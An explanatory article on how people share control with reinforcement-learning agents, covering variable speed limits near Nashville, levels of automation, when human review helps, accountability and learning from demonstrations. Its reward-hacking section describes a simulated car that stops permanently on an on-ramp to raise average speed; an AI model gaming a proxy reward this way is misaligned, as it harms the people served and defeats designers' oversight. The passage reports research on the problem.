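# Human and reinforcement-learning control of real-world systems, and when a person should stay in the loop

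## What it means to share control with a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. A program that chooses actions is called an agent, and agents trained this way now control physical systems as well as games. Since March 2024, a group of them has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The companies that run Europe's power grids, railways and airspace are working out how agents and other AI systems could help in their control rooms.

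People remain involved in all of these places, whether they design the agent, train it, take its advice, monitor it, overrule it, or drive on roads where it controls the signs. Shared control means any arrangement in which a person and an agent both influence the same action or process.

### How an agent learns to set a speed limit

Variable speed limits appear on electronic signs above the road and change with the traffic, mainly to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue. Most of these signs follow fixed rules. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rules with agents, one for each sign.

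At every step an agent receives a *state*, a description of the situation. Here the state is five numbers: the average speed of traffic at the sign, the occupancy there (roughly, the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor), the same two readings from the next sign upstream, and the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream. The agent then takes an *action*, which is to show a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The agents choose in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so that each can account for the limit at the sign ahead.

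The *reward* is the agent's score, and here it has three parts. The first takes off 10 points if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30. The second applies a US rule that the limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. An agent that breaks this rule loses 2 points for every 10 mph between the two limits. The third part rises from 0 to 1 with the measured speed of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues searched for weights that worked well and multiplied the parts by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose traffic is moving at 20 mph and the next sign ahead shows 30. An agent that picks 50 loses 2 points on the first part and 1.2 on the second, and gains about 0.1 on the third, for a total of roughly −3.1. An agent that picks 30 scores about 0.1.

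A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In this case it is a neural network, a very large adjustable formula, which turns the five numbers into a probability for each of the five limits. Training adjusts the network to raise the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + 0.99³ r₃ + …

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward sixty decisions ahead counts for about 55 per cent as much as an immediate one. A limit that earns slightly less reward now can therefore earn more overall if it leads to smoother traffic later. At the start of training, the network's choices are close to random. After each batch of decisions, the training algorithm compares the rewards that followed with those a second network predicted, and makes the choices that led to higher rewards than predicted more likely.

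An agent has to make bad choices to learn that they are bad, and on a real highway drivers would suffer the consequences, so most training happens in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues modelled a seven-mile stretch of the road with eight agents and repeatedly simulated a two-hour rush hour. Scores rose steeply during the first 10,000 time steps, or about eighty rush hours, and a whole training run took 12.5 hours on one desktop computer. Eighty rush hours on the real road would have taken about four months of weekday mornings.

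Agents trained in a simulator face different conditions on a real road. Real drivers behave in more varied ways than simulated ones, the weather changes, and sensor readings arrive late or wrong. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this difference on Interstate 24. They drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and ten real days, then compared every pair of datasets using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of data must be shifted to match another. The simulated runs were nearly identical to one another. The real days differed more among themselves, and they differed most from the simulated runs. The agents had also trained on one reading a minute, while the road's sensors delivered one every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the policy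 coped well with these differences. However, they based this on how often its choices satisfied the road agency's rules, and a speed limit can satisfy every rule without being the best one for the traffic.

### Why agents make awkward partners

An agent pursues the reward as written, which often differs slightly from what people want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a simulated highway on which a few automated cars can smooth the flow of human traffic. The real aim is short journeys for everybody, but a designer might reward average speed instead, because in ordinary driving a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. An automated car trained on average speed learned to stop permanently on the on-ramp. The vehicles behind it could not merge, so traffic already on the highway moved freely and the average speed rose.

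This is called reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues define it exactly. They start from a base policy, such as a model of how people normally drive. A reward is a *proxy* for the true one if the two are positively correlated (r > 0) over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less of the true reward than the base policy did. A designer can therefore check a reward carefully against familiar behaviour and still miss a flaw, because training leads the agent to behave in ways that nobody checked.

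*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the source of the on-ramp example, reports on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. Five of them produced agents that scored badly on the true reward. In four cases the behaviour changed abruptly as the model grew larger, so a more capable agent may behave badly even if the one it replaces behaved well.

Reward hacking is still an open problem. One remedy is to penalise an agent for straying from the base policy, but Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this gives weak protection if the true reward differs from the proxy in the most damaging way. They trained agents against the worst reward that the assumed correlation with the proxy allows, and improved the worst-case results in all their test environments. Their guarantee covers only states and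 actions that the base policy also visits.

A second difficulty is that an agent can fail in situations that were absent from its training. Every sign in the Nashville simulator had a top limit of 70 mph. On the real road, six westbound signs near the city centre have a lower legal maximum, and the agents' five-number state does not include that information. In light traffic, the agents kept choosing limits above the legal maximum. A safety guard, a fixed rule that blocks or changes an agent's action when it breaks a constraint, lowered each choice to the legal figure. Such corrections made up 16 per cent of westbound decisions over six months, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, a study of the live system by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They did no harm, because the engineers had anticipated the problem.

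An agent can sometimes handle unfamiliar situations. When Zhang and colleagues fed the *MARVEL* policy sensor data from a January morning in 2024, without letting it control the signs, it responded sensibly to a jam behind a crash, although its training had included no crashes. This is hard for a human partner because the agent outputs a speed limit that looks the same whether or not the agent can handle the situation.

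It also comes without a reason. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast models that a person can read directly, such as decision trees, with neural networks, which need a separate method to explain their choices afterward. In *MARVEL*, Zhang and colleagues attempted such an explanation. They took five examples of each of six kinds of change, such as a drop from 70 to 30, and calculated how much each input had contributed to the choice. Local speed and occupancy mattered most when an agent moved into or out of a jam, and in the zones between, the choice made for the sign ahead mattered more. This ranking helps a designer check the system, but it covers thirty examples, and an operator (the person responsible for the system while it runs) could hardly use it to dispute a particular limit during the morning rush. After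 six months of live operation, Zhang and colleagues still listed distilling the policy (training a simpler model to copy it) to understand its logic as future work.

### Where people come in

Some people work with the agent only during training. They may demonstrate the task for it to copy, or let it act and take over when it errs, with each takeover becoming training data. Others work with the trained agent. An advisory system recommends actions, which a person carries out or ignores. An approver has a stronger position, because the agent prepares an action but cannot take it until the approver agrees. A supervisor watches an agent that acts by itself, and can override it by substituting a different action.

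Members of the public whom the agent affects, such as drivers and rail passengers, also shape the result, although they never operate the controls. Zhang and colleagues trained the speed-limit agents assuming that only 5 per cent of drivers would comply with the signs. The Tennessee authorities required posted limits to stay close to the actual speed of traffic so that motorists could understand them, even though this ruled out more unusual ways of dissolving traffic waves.

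Engineers describe a person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* if they must act or approve before the agent's decision takes effect. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe a proposed assistant for power-grid control rooms that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines and leave the decision to the operator. A tool of this general type, GridOptions, is already in a grid control room and finds its suggestions by mathematical optimisation. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, explain that it sets out several options with evidence for and against each, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. One aim is to limit over-reliance, which means accepting an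 agent's action when it is wrong.

*On the loop* means that the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Railway operators are exploring a version of this for handling timetable disruptions. Mussi and colleagues describe a system that would detect a disruption, choose new routes or platforms and carry out the changes, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains take priority.

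A person is *out of the loop* if the agent acts and nobody is watching in time to change the outcome. The speed-limit signs are an example, even though staff at a traffic management centre monitor the road, because the signs can change every 30 seconds and no operator approves a change before drivers see it. In data from January to June 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that the agents responded to unexpected jams in under a minute on average. The centre's records began more than nine minutes after the jam did, and 209 of the 546 jams had no matching record. Staff may well have noticed a jam before they logged it.

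The same staff have other roles in the system. During roadworks they can lower the maximum speed, which then limits what the agents can choose. Some have also begun to treat an odd change in the signs as an alarm and turn a nearby camera to the spot, so they also receive information from the agents. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a person is in the loop for a particular decision over a particular span of time than for a whole system. The algorithm doesn't determine the answer, since one airspace system that Mussi and colleagues discuss could recommend its plans or apply them automatically.

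### Levels of automation

Attempts to grade these arrangements go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous undersea robots did not exist and failures at sea were expensive, so the practical course was to add some computer assistance and leave the planning to people. The report sets out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. At higher levels, the computer offers options, then suggests one, then acts if the person approves, then acts unless the person stops it. At the highest level, the computer does everything and decides whether to tell anyone.

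A single number hides a good deal, because a system can be highly automatic in one respect and manual in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. They also pointed out that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so the person left with one function has a different job from before, and not simply a smaller one. Applied to two of the systems above, the division looks like this:

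| Function | Speed-limit signs near Nashville | Proposed power-grid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar measures traffic; operators record incidents | Instruments and forecasts supply the state of the grid |
| Analysis | Software fills gaps in the data and picks the most relevant sensor | Assistant and operator both explore possible remedies |
| Decision | Agent chooses a limit; fixed rules correct it | Assistant recommends; operator chooses |
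| Action | Software posts the limit; drivers slow down or do not | Operator carries out the remedy |

The main criticism of such scales is that they assume more automation always means less human control, although a good design can increase both. Researchers who study complex working plants add that the models often fail to predict what operators do.

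## Deciding whether a person should be in the loop, and in what role

A scale of automation describes an arrangement after someone has chosen it. To choose one, a designer first has to ask whether the person or the agent is better at the task, and in which cases. The next questions are whether the person can recognise those cases as they arise and has time to act on them, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether anyone can undo it. The last question is who will answer for the outcome. The order matters because having plenty of time to review the agent's mistakes is of little use if the person cannot recognise them.

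Across well over a hundred experiments, a person and a machine together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Many people assume the pair must do at least as well, because each can cover for the other's mistakes.

### Who is better, and at which cases

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did it together. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all. Vaccaro and colleagues put these on a common scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a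 medium one.

Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So AI usually helped the people who used it, but on average, using only the stronger partner would have worked better still. A study that reports only the improvement over unaided people omits the comparison with the stronger partner, which is the one a designer most needs.

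The average combines two opposite results. When people alone beat the AI, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone beat people, the team fell well short of the AI (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies found both results with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, four points below the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

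The kind of task mattered too. Working as a team reduced performance when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It seemed to improve performance when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Setting a speed limit or assigning a train to a platform is a choice from a fixed set.

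Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which writes text and makes images. Their paper, *AutoAnalysis*, describes a set of AI agents that finds, reads and codes new studies on a schedule. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than unaided people (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 comparisons had measured the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20.

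The most encouraging result of 2024 looks weaker in the new data. Human-AI teams outperformed unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was, so a designer should not count on a skilled operator benefiting much from a weaker agent.

Both analyses provide weak evidence that dividing the work between people and AI helps. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision about the same case. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect was positive but far too imprecise to support a conclusion. In the 2026 data, some division of labour was associated with better results against both benchmarks. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so whether the division caused the better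 results still needs testing.

A system can also combine human and machine judgments without giving one person the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and machines made different errors, which partly cancelled out. Similarly, when one operator works with one agent, the weaker partner can still contribute if the two make different mistakes.

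Some of those places are known in advance, and a person may be unnecessary there. In Nashville, a safety guard was enough to correct the agents' illegal speed limits. A person is more useful where nobody could have written the rule beforehand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues for human involvement partly because people can understand and respond to situations in ways that nobody can codify. A dispatcher might hear over the phone that a substation smells of burning when no sensor has reported a problem.

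### Whether the person can tell the cases apart

A person who knows better than an algorithm in some cases can improve its decisions only if they recognize those cases. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people actually use algorithms. Most of that research found that people are poor at judging an algorithm's output, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. As one exception, Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

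Green also gives a reason to expect staff to struggle with overseeing an algorithm. An agency adopts the algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

This seems right for predictions about people but less convincing for some engineering problems. A remedy for an overloaded power line can be hard to find but fairly easy to check, because the operator can run it through a simulator before using it. There is no similar check for a suspicious hotel review. So before appointing a reviewer, it makes sense to ask what they would check the agent's choice against. If they would rely only on experience, someone should test whether that is enough.

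Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested people in a job closer to supervising a controller. They showed 274 volunteers ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone ran into trouble, volunteers had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject all the options. Some could choose from all six possible actions, while for others software had ruled out unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always among the options until the final round, which always ended in a crash.

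The volunteers with two, four and six options did not differ detectably in accuracy. Only those with a single option did better, and they had no decision to make. The volunteers were not trained drone operators, who might well have done better. Still, the result suggests that a person won't necessarily make good use of whatever choice a designer leaves them.

### Whether there is time

Some control decisions leave plenty of time to think. The GridOptions tool works on forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. Air traffic planners can balance flights against controllers' workloads up to a week in advance, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that this lets them review a recommendation properly. At the other extreme, a speed limit on Interstate 24 can change after 30 seconds.

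A supervisor on the loop must be able to notice a fault, decide what to do, and have the correction take effect before the damage becomes permanent. The Nashville traffic centre took about nine minutes on average to log a jam, long enough for a speed limit sign to change eighteen times. Staff therefore cannot catch a single bad limit, though they can still fix a fault that lasts all morning.

Time is also one reason the experiments above carry over only partly to control. Most of them used one-off decisions, such as judging a series of unrelated hotel reviews. When an operator overrides a speed limit, the change alters the traffic at the signs further along, and the agents there have to respond to conditions that their own policy might never have produced. A single override can do good or harm for many steps afterwards, and experiments that score answers one at a time would not measure this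 effect.

Other differences work in the operator's favour. A poor speed limit has visible effects, and either partner can correct it at the next step.

The experiments also tested advice much more than supervision. A person who receives advice has to make a decision, but a supervisor who does nothing accepts the agent's action, so a distracted supervisor looks the same as a satisfied one. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded tasks that one partner cannot do alone. Much of modern control involves such tasks, since no team of operators could reset every sign on 17 miles of highway twice a minute.

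The reasoning in these studies therefore applies to real systems better than their numbers do. A person who performs worse than the agent and cannot recognise its mistakes will make results worse in a control room as well as in a laboratory, but only a trial with the real operators can show how much worse.

### When a veto does more good than harm

Suppose an agent proposes actions and a reviewer can overturn them. Let *p* be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns by mistake. A missed error does harm *M*, a needless override does harm *W*, and every review adds a burden *D* in delay and staff time.

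Without a reviewer, the expected harm per decision is *pM*. With one, it is

p(1 − c)M + (1 − p)fW + D

The veto helps when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

pcM > (1 − p)fW + D

In words, the harm avoided by catching errors must exceed the harm from overturning good decisions, plus delay and staffing.

It is hard for a reviewer to improve on a good agent, because the agent leaves few errors to catch and many correct decisions to overturn by mistake. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a seemingly capable reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors and overturns only 3 per cent of the correct decisions. The reviewer catches 12 errors and misses 8, but also overturns about 29 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 37.

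Now suppose the reviewer sees only 100 cases the agent has flagged as doubtful, which contain 14 of the 20 errors. With the same skill, the reviewer catches about 8 errors and spoils 2 or 3 good decisions, so the total number of errors falls to about 14.

| | No review | All 1,000 reviewed | 100 flagged cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors caught | 0 | 12 | 8.4 |
| Agent's errors missed | 20 | 8 | 11.6 |
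| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 20 | 37.4 | 14.2 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the agent is wrong in 2 per cent of all cases and 14 per cent of flagged cases. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious and reviews are free, this reviewer improves results only when the agent is wrong in more than about 4.8 per cent of the cases reviewed. A useful reviewer could therefore become harmful as the agent improves, even if the reviewer's own performance stays the same.

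Mistakes also need to be weighted by the harm they do, which is rarely equal. The full review prevents 12 missed errors but causes 29.4 needless overrides, so it is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a needless override (29.4 ÷ 12 = 2.45), before counting delay and staffing. Many safety decisions easily meet that condition. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that an overloaded power line can set off a chain of failures that ends in a large blackout, while rejecting a sound remedy may only mean using a more expensive one.

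Even then, reviewing everything may not be the best choice. Going from the 100 flagged cases to all 1,000 catches 3.6 more errors but adds 26.8 needless overrides. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 7.5 times as harmful as a needless override, and the ratio must be higher still once staff time is counted. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, reviewing the flagged cases has a net benefit equal to avoiding 81 needless overrides, and reviewing the other 900 cases adds only about nine.

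A designer can also improve the balance by making needless overrides less harmful, which depends on what happens after a veto. A train can usually stop and wait while somebody works out what to do, so a mistaken veto causes some delay. A mistaken veto may create a new conflict for an aircraft in flight, because it cannot stop. When somebody can undo the agent's mistakes before they do much damage, missing one is less harmful, so there is less reason to hold up every decision for approval.

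The calculation assumes that every override either corrects a wrong decision or spoils a right one, but an operator may also replace one acceptable action with another, or one bad action with a different bad one. It also requires a catch rate, which is hard to measure when errors are rare. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors in a trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent, which would put the break-even cost ratio anywhere from 3.8 down to 1.9.

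Average accuracy can also mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including despite lower average accuracy, if that person prevents rare and very severe errors. In such a system, a reviewer should be judged by the share of those severe errors they catch. A reviewer who catches many trivial mistakes but misses the one that blacks out a city is not worth including.

### Who answers for the outcome

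Some philosophers would keep a person in the loop even when the calculation favors removing the reviewer. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka considers people who receive a life sentence or learn that nobody will pay for the treatment that could save them. Susienka argues that they deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for a human life, which a machine cannot provide even if it reaches the right verdict every time. On this view, handing over such decisions also harms the people who used to make them, because they lose some of their capacity to take responsibility for their own society.

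Susienka limits the argument, which rests on what people owe each other in particular roles, such as doctor and patient or judge and defendant. Susienka treats self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons separately, partly because people often cannot retake control of them effectively in time. Setting a speed limit seems even further from what a doctor or judge does. If a human reviewer turns 20 bad limits into 37, drivers face 17 more of them, and no driver has received individual consideration in return. Deciding which district loses power in a shortage is closer to Susienka's cases, so the argument has more force there.

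A more practical argument for keeping a person in the loop is that somebody has to be answerable when things go wrong, and only a person can be. But the person nearest the controls may have had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

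Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but other people had designed the instruments, tolerated a pipe that kept clogging, and cut corners on valve tests.

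The same thing happened faster in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

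Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. By then investigators had spent months on the cause, and the technicians had no way to know about the overdoses. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it, which is the position of a supervisor with an override button.

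In a related criticism, Green argues that oversight policies let an agency defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and blame that person when the algorithm fails. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation rather than the technology. The chief had admitted that the system, used alone, would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time.

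Experiments suggest that ordinary people assign blame in much the same way. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two studies with 780 participants, who read about an AI triage system whose misjudgment led to a patient's death. They blamed the nurse about equally whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only watched and could step in, and far less when the nurse had no part in the decision. Evidence of poor design increased the blame on the hospital's board and technical staff but did not reduce the blame on the nurse. These results suggest that moving an operator from approving decisions to watching them reduces the operator's control without reducing the blame they receive.

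In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that volunteers with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two or more. They also felt they understood less and had less influence on the result. These are close to the two conditions philosophers usually set for moral responsibility: a person must understand the situation well enough, and their actions must make a difference. Formal authority does not guarantee either. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can redirect a person's attention and confidence while officially leaving the final decision to them.

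Mainz, Munch and Bjerring go further and question whether having a human culprit is always desirable. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is itself bad for a person, which gives one reason to prefer automated decisions where the risk of wrongdoing is high. Other reasons can outweigh this one, and an organisation that used it to escape all accountability would be hard to defend.

A better response is to hold people responsible for what they control. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. For a road or a power grid, named managers would then answer for deploying the agent, setting its limits and staffing the control room. The operator would answer for what an operator could reasonably have seen and changed. The need for accountability is a strong reason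 to have responsible people somewhere in the system, but only a weak reason to put one at the controls with seven seconds to decide.

### Matching the role to the conditions

Green sorts government decisions by how much individual judgement they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm should do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement may make decisions worse. If it needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. For physical control, the choice should also depend on how much time there is to act and whether the action can be reversed.

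People can also have different roles within one system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends assigning these roles by what is at stake and requiring human approval only for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people, because reviewers who must approve everything quickly tend to do so without proper scrutiny. Another layer of people, sometimes described as "over the loop", sets an agent's objectives and reviews its overall results. They can oversee any number of decisions this way, but they learn about harm to individuals late.

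The table applies these considerations to the roles a person could take. Laws that require human oversight may rule out some of the less involved roles.

| Conditions | Role for the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision depends on competing values or individual circumstances, and the agent is unproven | Decides alone | Choosing which district loses power in a shortage |
| The person can check a proposal against something solid, and has minutes or days to do so | Decides, with advice from the agent | GridOptions; air traffic planning days ahead |
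| The agent is better overall, its doubtful cases are identifiable, and some errors are permanent | Approves the flagged or high-stakes cases only | The review of 100 flagged cases out of 1,000 |
| The agent is better overall, and faults develop slowly enough for someone to notice and reverse them | Watches and can override | Rerouting trains after a disruption |
| The agent is reliable, decisions come too fast to review, single errors do little harm, and fixed rules can block the known dangers | Sets the limits and reviews results afterwards | Speed-limit signs near Nashville |
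| The agent is unreliable, decisions come too fast to review, and errors are permanent | None that would make the agent safe: keep it out of control | An untested agent in charge of emergency braking |

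## Training an agent with human demonstrations and corrections

Each role in the table above requires an agent that can already do the job. People can also help while the agent is still learning, and on some tasks it learns nothing useful without them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to push a memory card into a computer motherboard. An agent that learned by trial and error alone never succeeded. The agent succeeded in 48 of 100 trials when given 200 recorded human demonstrations, but in all 100 when given only 20 to 30 demonstrations and a person who took over when the robot went wrong.

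Trial and error probably failed because the robot earned a reward only when the card was fully in its slot. Random movements almost never got the card there, so the robot had no success to learn from.

### What a person can contribute

In a full demonstration, a person does the whole task while a computer records the state and the person's action at every step. An agent can then learn by imitation, adjusting its network until it predicts the recorded actions. But a good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of steering back from the edge. An agent that copies them drifts slightly, reaches a position for which it has no examples, and drifts further.

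In policy correction, a person takes over when the agent errs. This fills this gap because the new examples start from the positions that the agent's mistakes lead to. The person steers only part of the time but has to watch throughout.

A person can also give the agent extra rewards. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the person's score to the one the environment provides. This takes little effort, but it changes what the agent pursues. Suppose a person gives a drone one point whenever it moves closer to an intruder and subtracts nothing when it moves away. The drone can then earn points indefinitely by flying back and forth. A safer rule gives one point for each metre closer and takes one away for each metre farther. Before discounting, the total is always the starting distance minus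 the final distance, so a detour adds nothing.

### How human examples enter the learning

Many agents learn a value, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each state *s*. It estimates the discounted return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest value. After each step, training moves Q(s, a) towards

reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

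where γ is the discount factor.

Recorded demonstrations contain only the actions that the person took. The network's values for all other actions therefore come from its arbitrary starting settings, and some are far too high. Because the rule above uses the highest value in the next state, it can use one of these meaningless values and spread the error to earlier states.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, prevented this with a *margin loss*, a penalty that training tries to reduce to zero:

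J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action. The margin *l* is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other one. The loss reaches zero only when the demonstrator's action has a value at least 0.8 higher than any alternative. Take a drone that can turn left or right, and a demonstrator who turned left:

| Stage of training | Q(left) | Q(right) | Larger of Q(left) and Q(right) + 0.8 | Margin loss |
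|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| End | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 |

By the middle row, the agent would already turn left, but training continues to widen the gap between the two values until the value for left is higher by the full margin.

The margin loss alone would produce an imitator, with values that have no connection to the rewards. Hester and colleagues therefore combined four losses:

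J = J_1 + λ₁J_10 + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

J_1 measures the error in the one-step rule. J_10 measures it over ten steps, which spreads information about a reward to earlier states faster. J_L2 keeps the network's parameters small so that it doesn't just memorise a few recordings. The first two weights (λ₁ and λ₂) were 1 and the last was 0.00001. The agent first trained on the demonstrations alone, then began to act and also learn from its own experience. The margin loss applied only to the human data.

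"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" trained an agent on 42 Atari games, using between three and twelve recorded human plays of each. Over the first million steps, the agent outscored a similar agent trained without demonstrations in 41 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent trained with demonstrations also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games. An agent trained only to imitate the demonstrations did worse than the demonstrator in every game.

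The margin can also preserve a human mistake. Suppose the agent's own experience shows that turning left is worth 0.5 and turning right 0.9, so the demonstrator chose badly. Writing L and R for the two learned values, and giving both kinds of loss equal weight, training minimises

(L − 0.5)² + (R − 0.9)² + (R + 0.8 − L)

The minimum is at L = 1.0 and R = 0.4, so the agent keeps turning left. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why demonstration quality matters even when the agent also learns from rewards.

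Agents that choose from a continuous range, such as any steering angle, need a different formula. Arabneydi and colleagues use a weighted sum, which without a small term for keeping outputs moderate amounts to

loss = −β × Q(s, a) + (1 − β) × (a − a_H)²

where *a* is the agent's action and a_H the human's. If β is 1, the agent considers only the estimated return, and if β is 0, it only imitates. Say that copying the person has a value of 0.6, while an action 0.5 units away has a value of 0.8. The agent departs from the person's choice once β exceeds about 0.56. A designer can start with a low β and raise it as the agent's own estimates improve.

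Human examples are also scarce, and an agent soon produces far more experience of its own. Each step goes into a *replay memory*, from which training draws small random batches. If a person contributed 5,000 of the 100,000 steps in a single memory, a batch of 64 would contain about three human steps. Most systems therefore store human and agent experience separately and draw a fixed share from each. Luo and colleagues take half of every batch from the human memory. They store corrections in both memories, but the agent's own steps only in the agent's memory. Hester and colleagues use one memory, but they never overwrite the demonstrations, and they draw them more often than uniform random sampling would.

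### Defending an airport

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with corrections on a task closer to control-room work. In its two-dimensional simulator, five defending drones protect an airport's restricted zone from one intruder. A defender must get within 10 metres of the intruder before it reaches the zone. The drones fly at no more than 10 metres a second, so the defenders must anticipate where the intruder is going. The ground radar has a 5 per cent chance of missing the intruder in any second.

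Each defending drone receives 12 numbers, which give its position relative to the intruder and the zone over the last three time steps. It cannot see the other defenders, and it chooses only which way to turn. The team gains 1 point for stopping the intruder and loses 1 if the intruder gets through. Each defender also earns a small reward for closing the distance.

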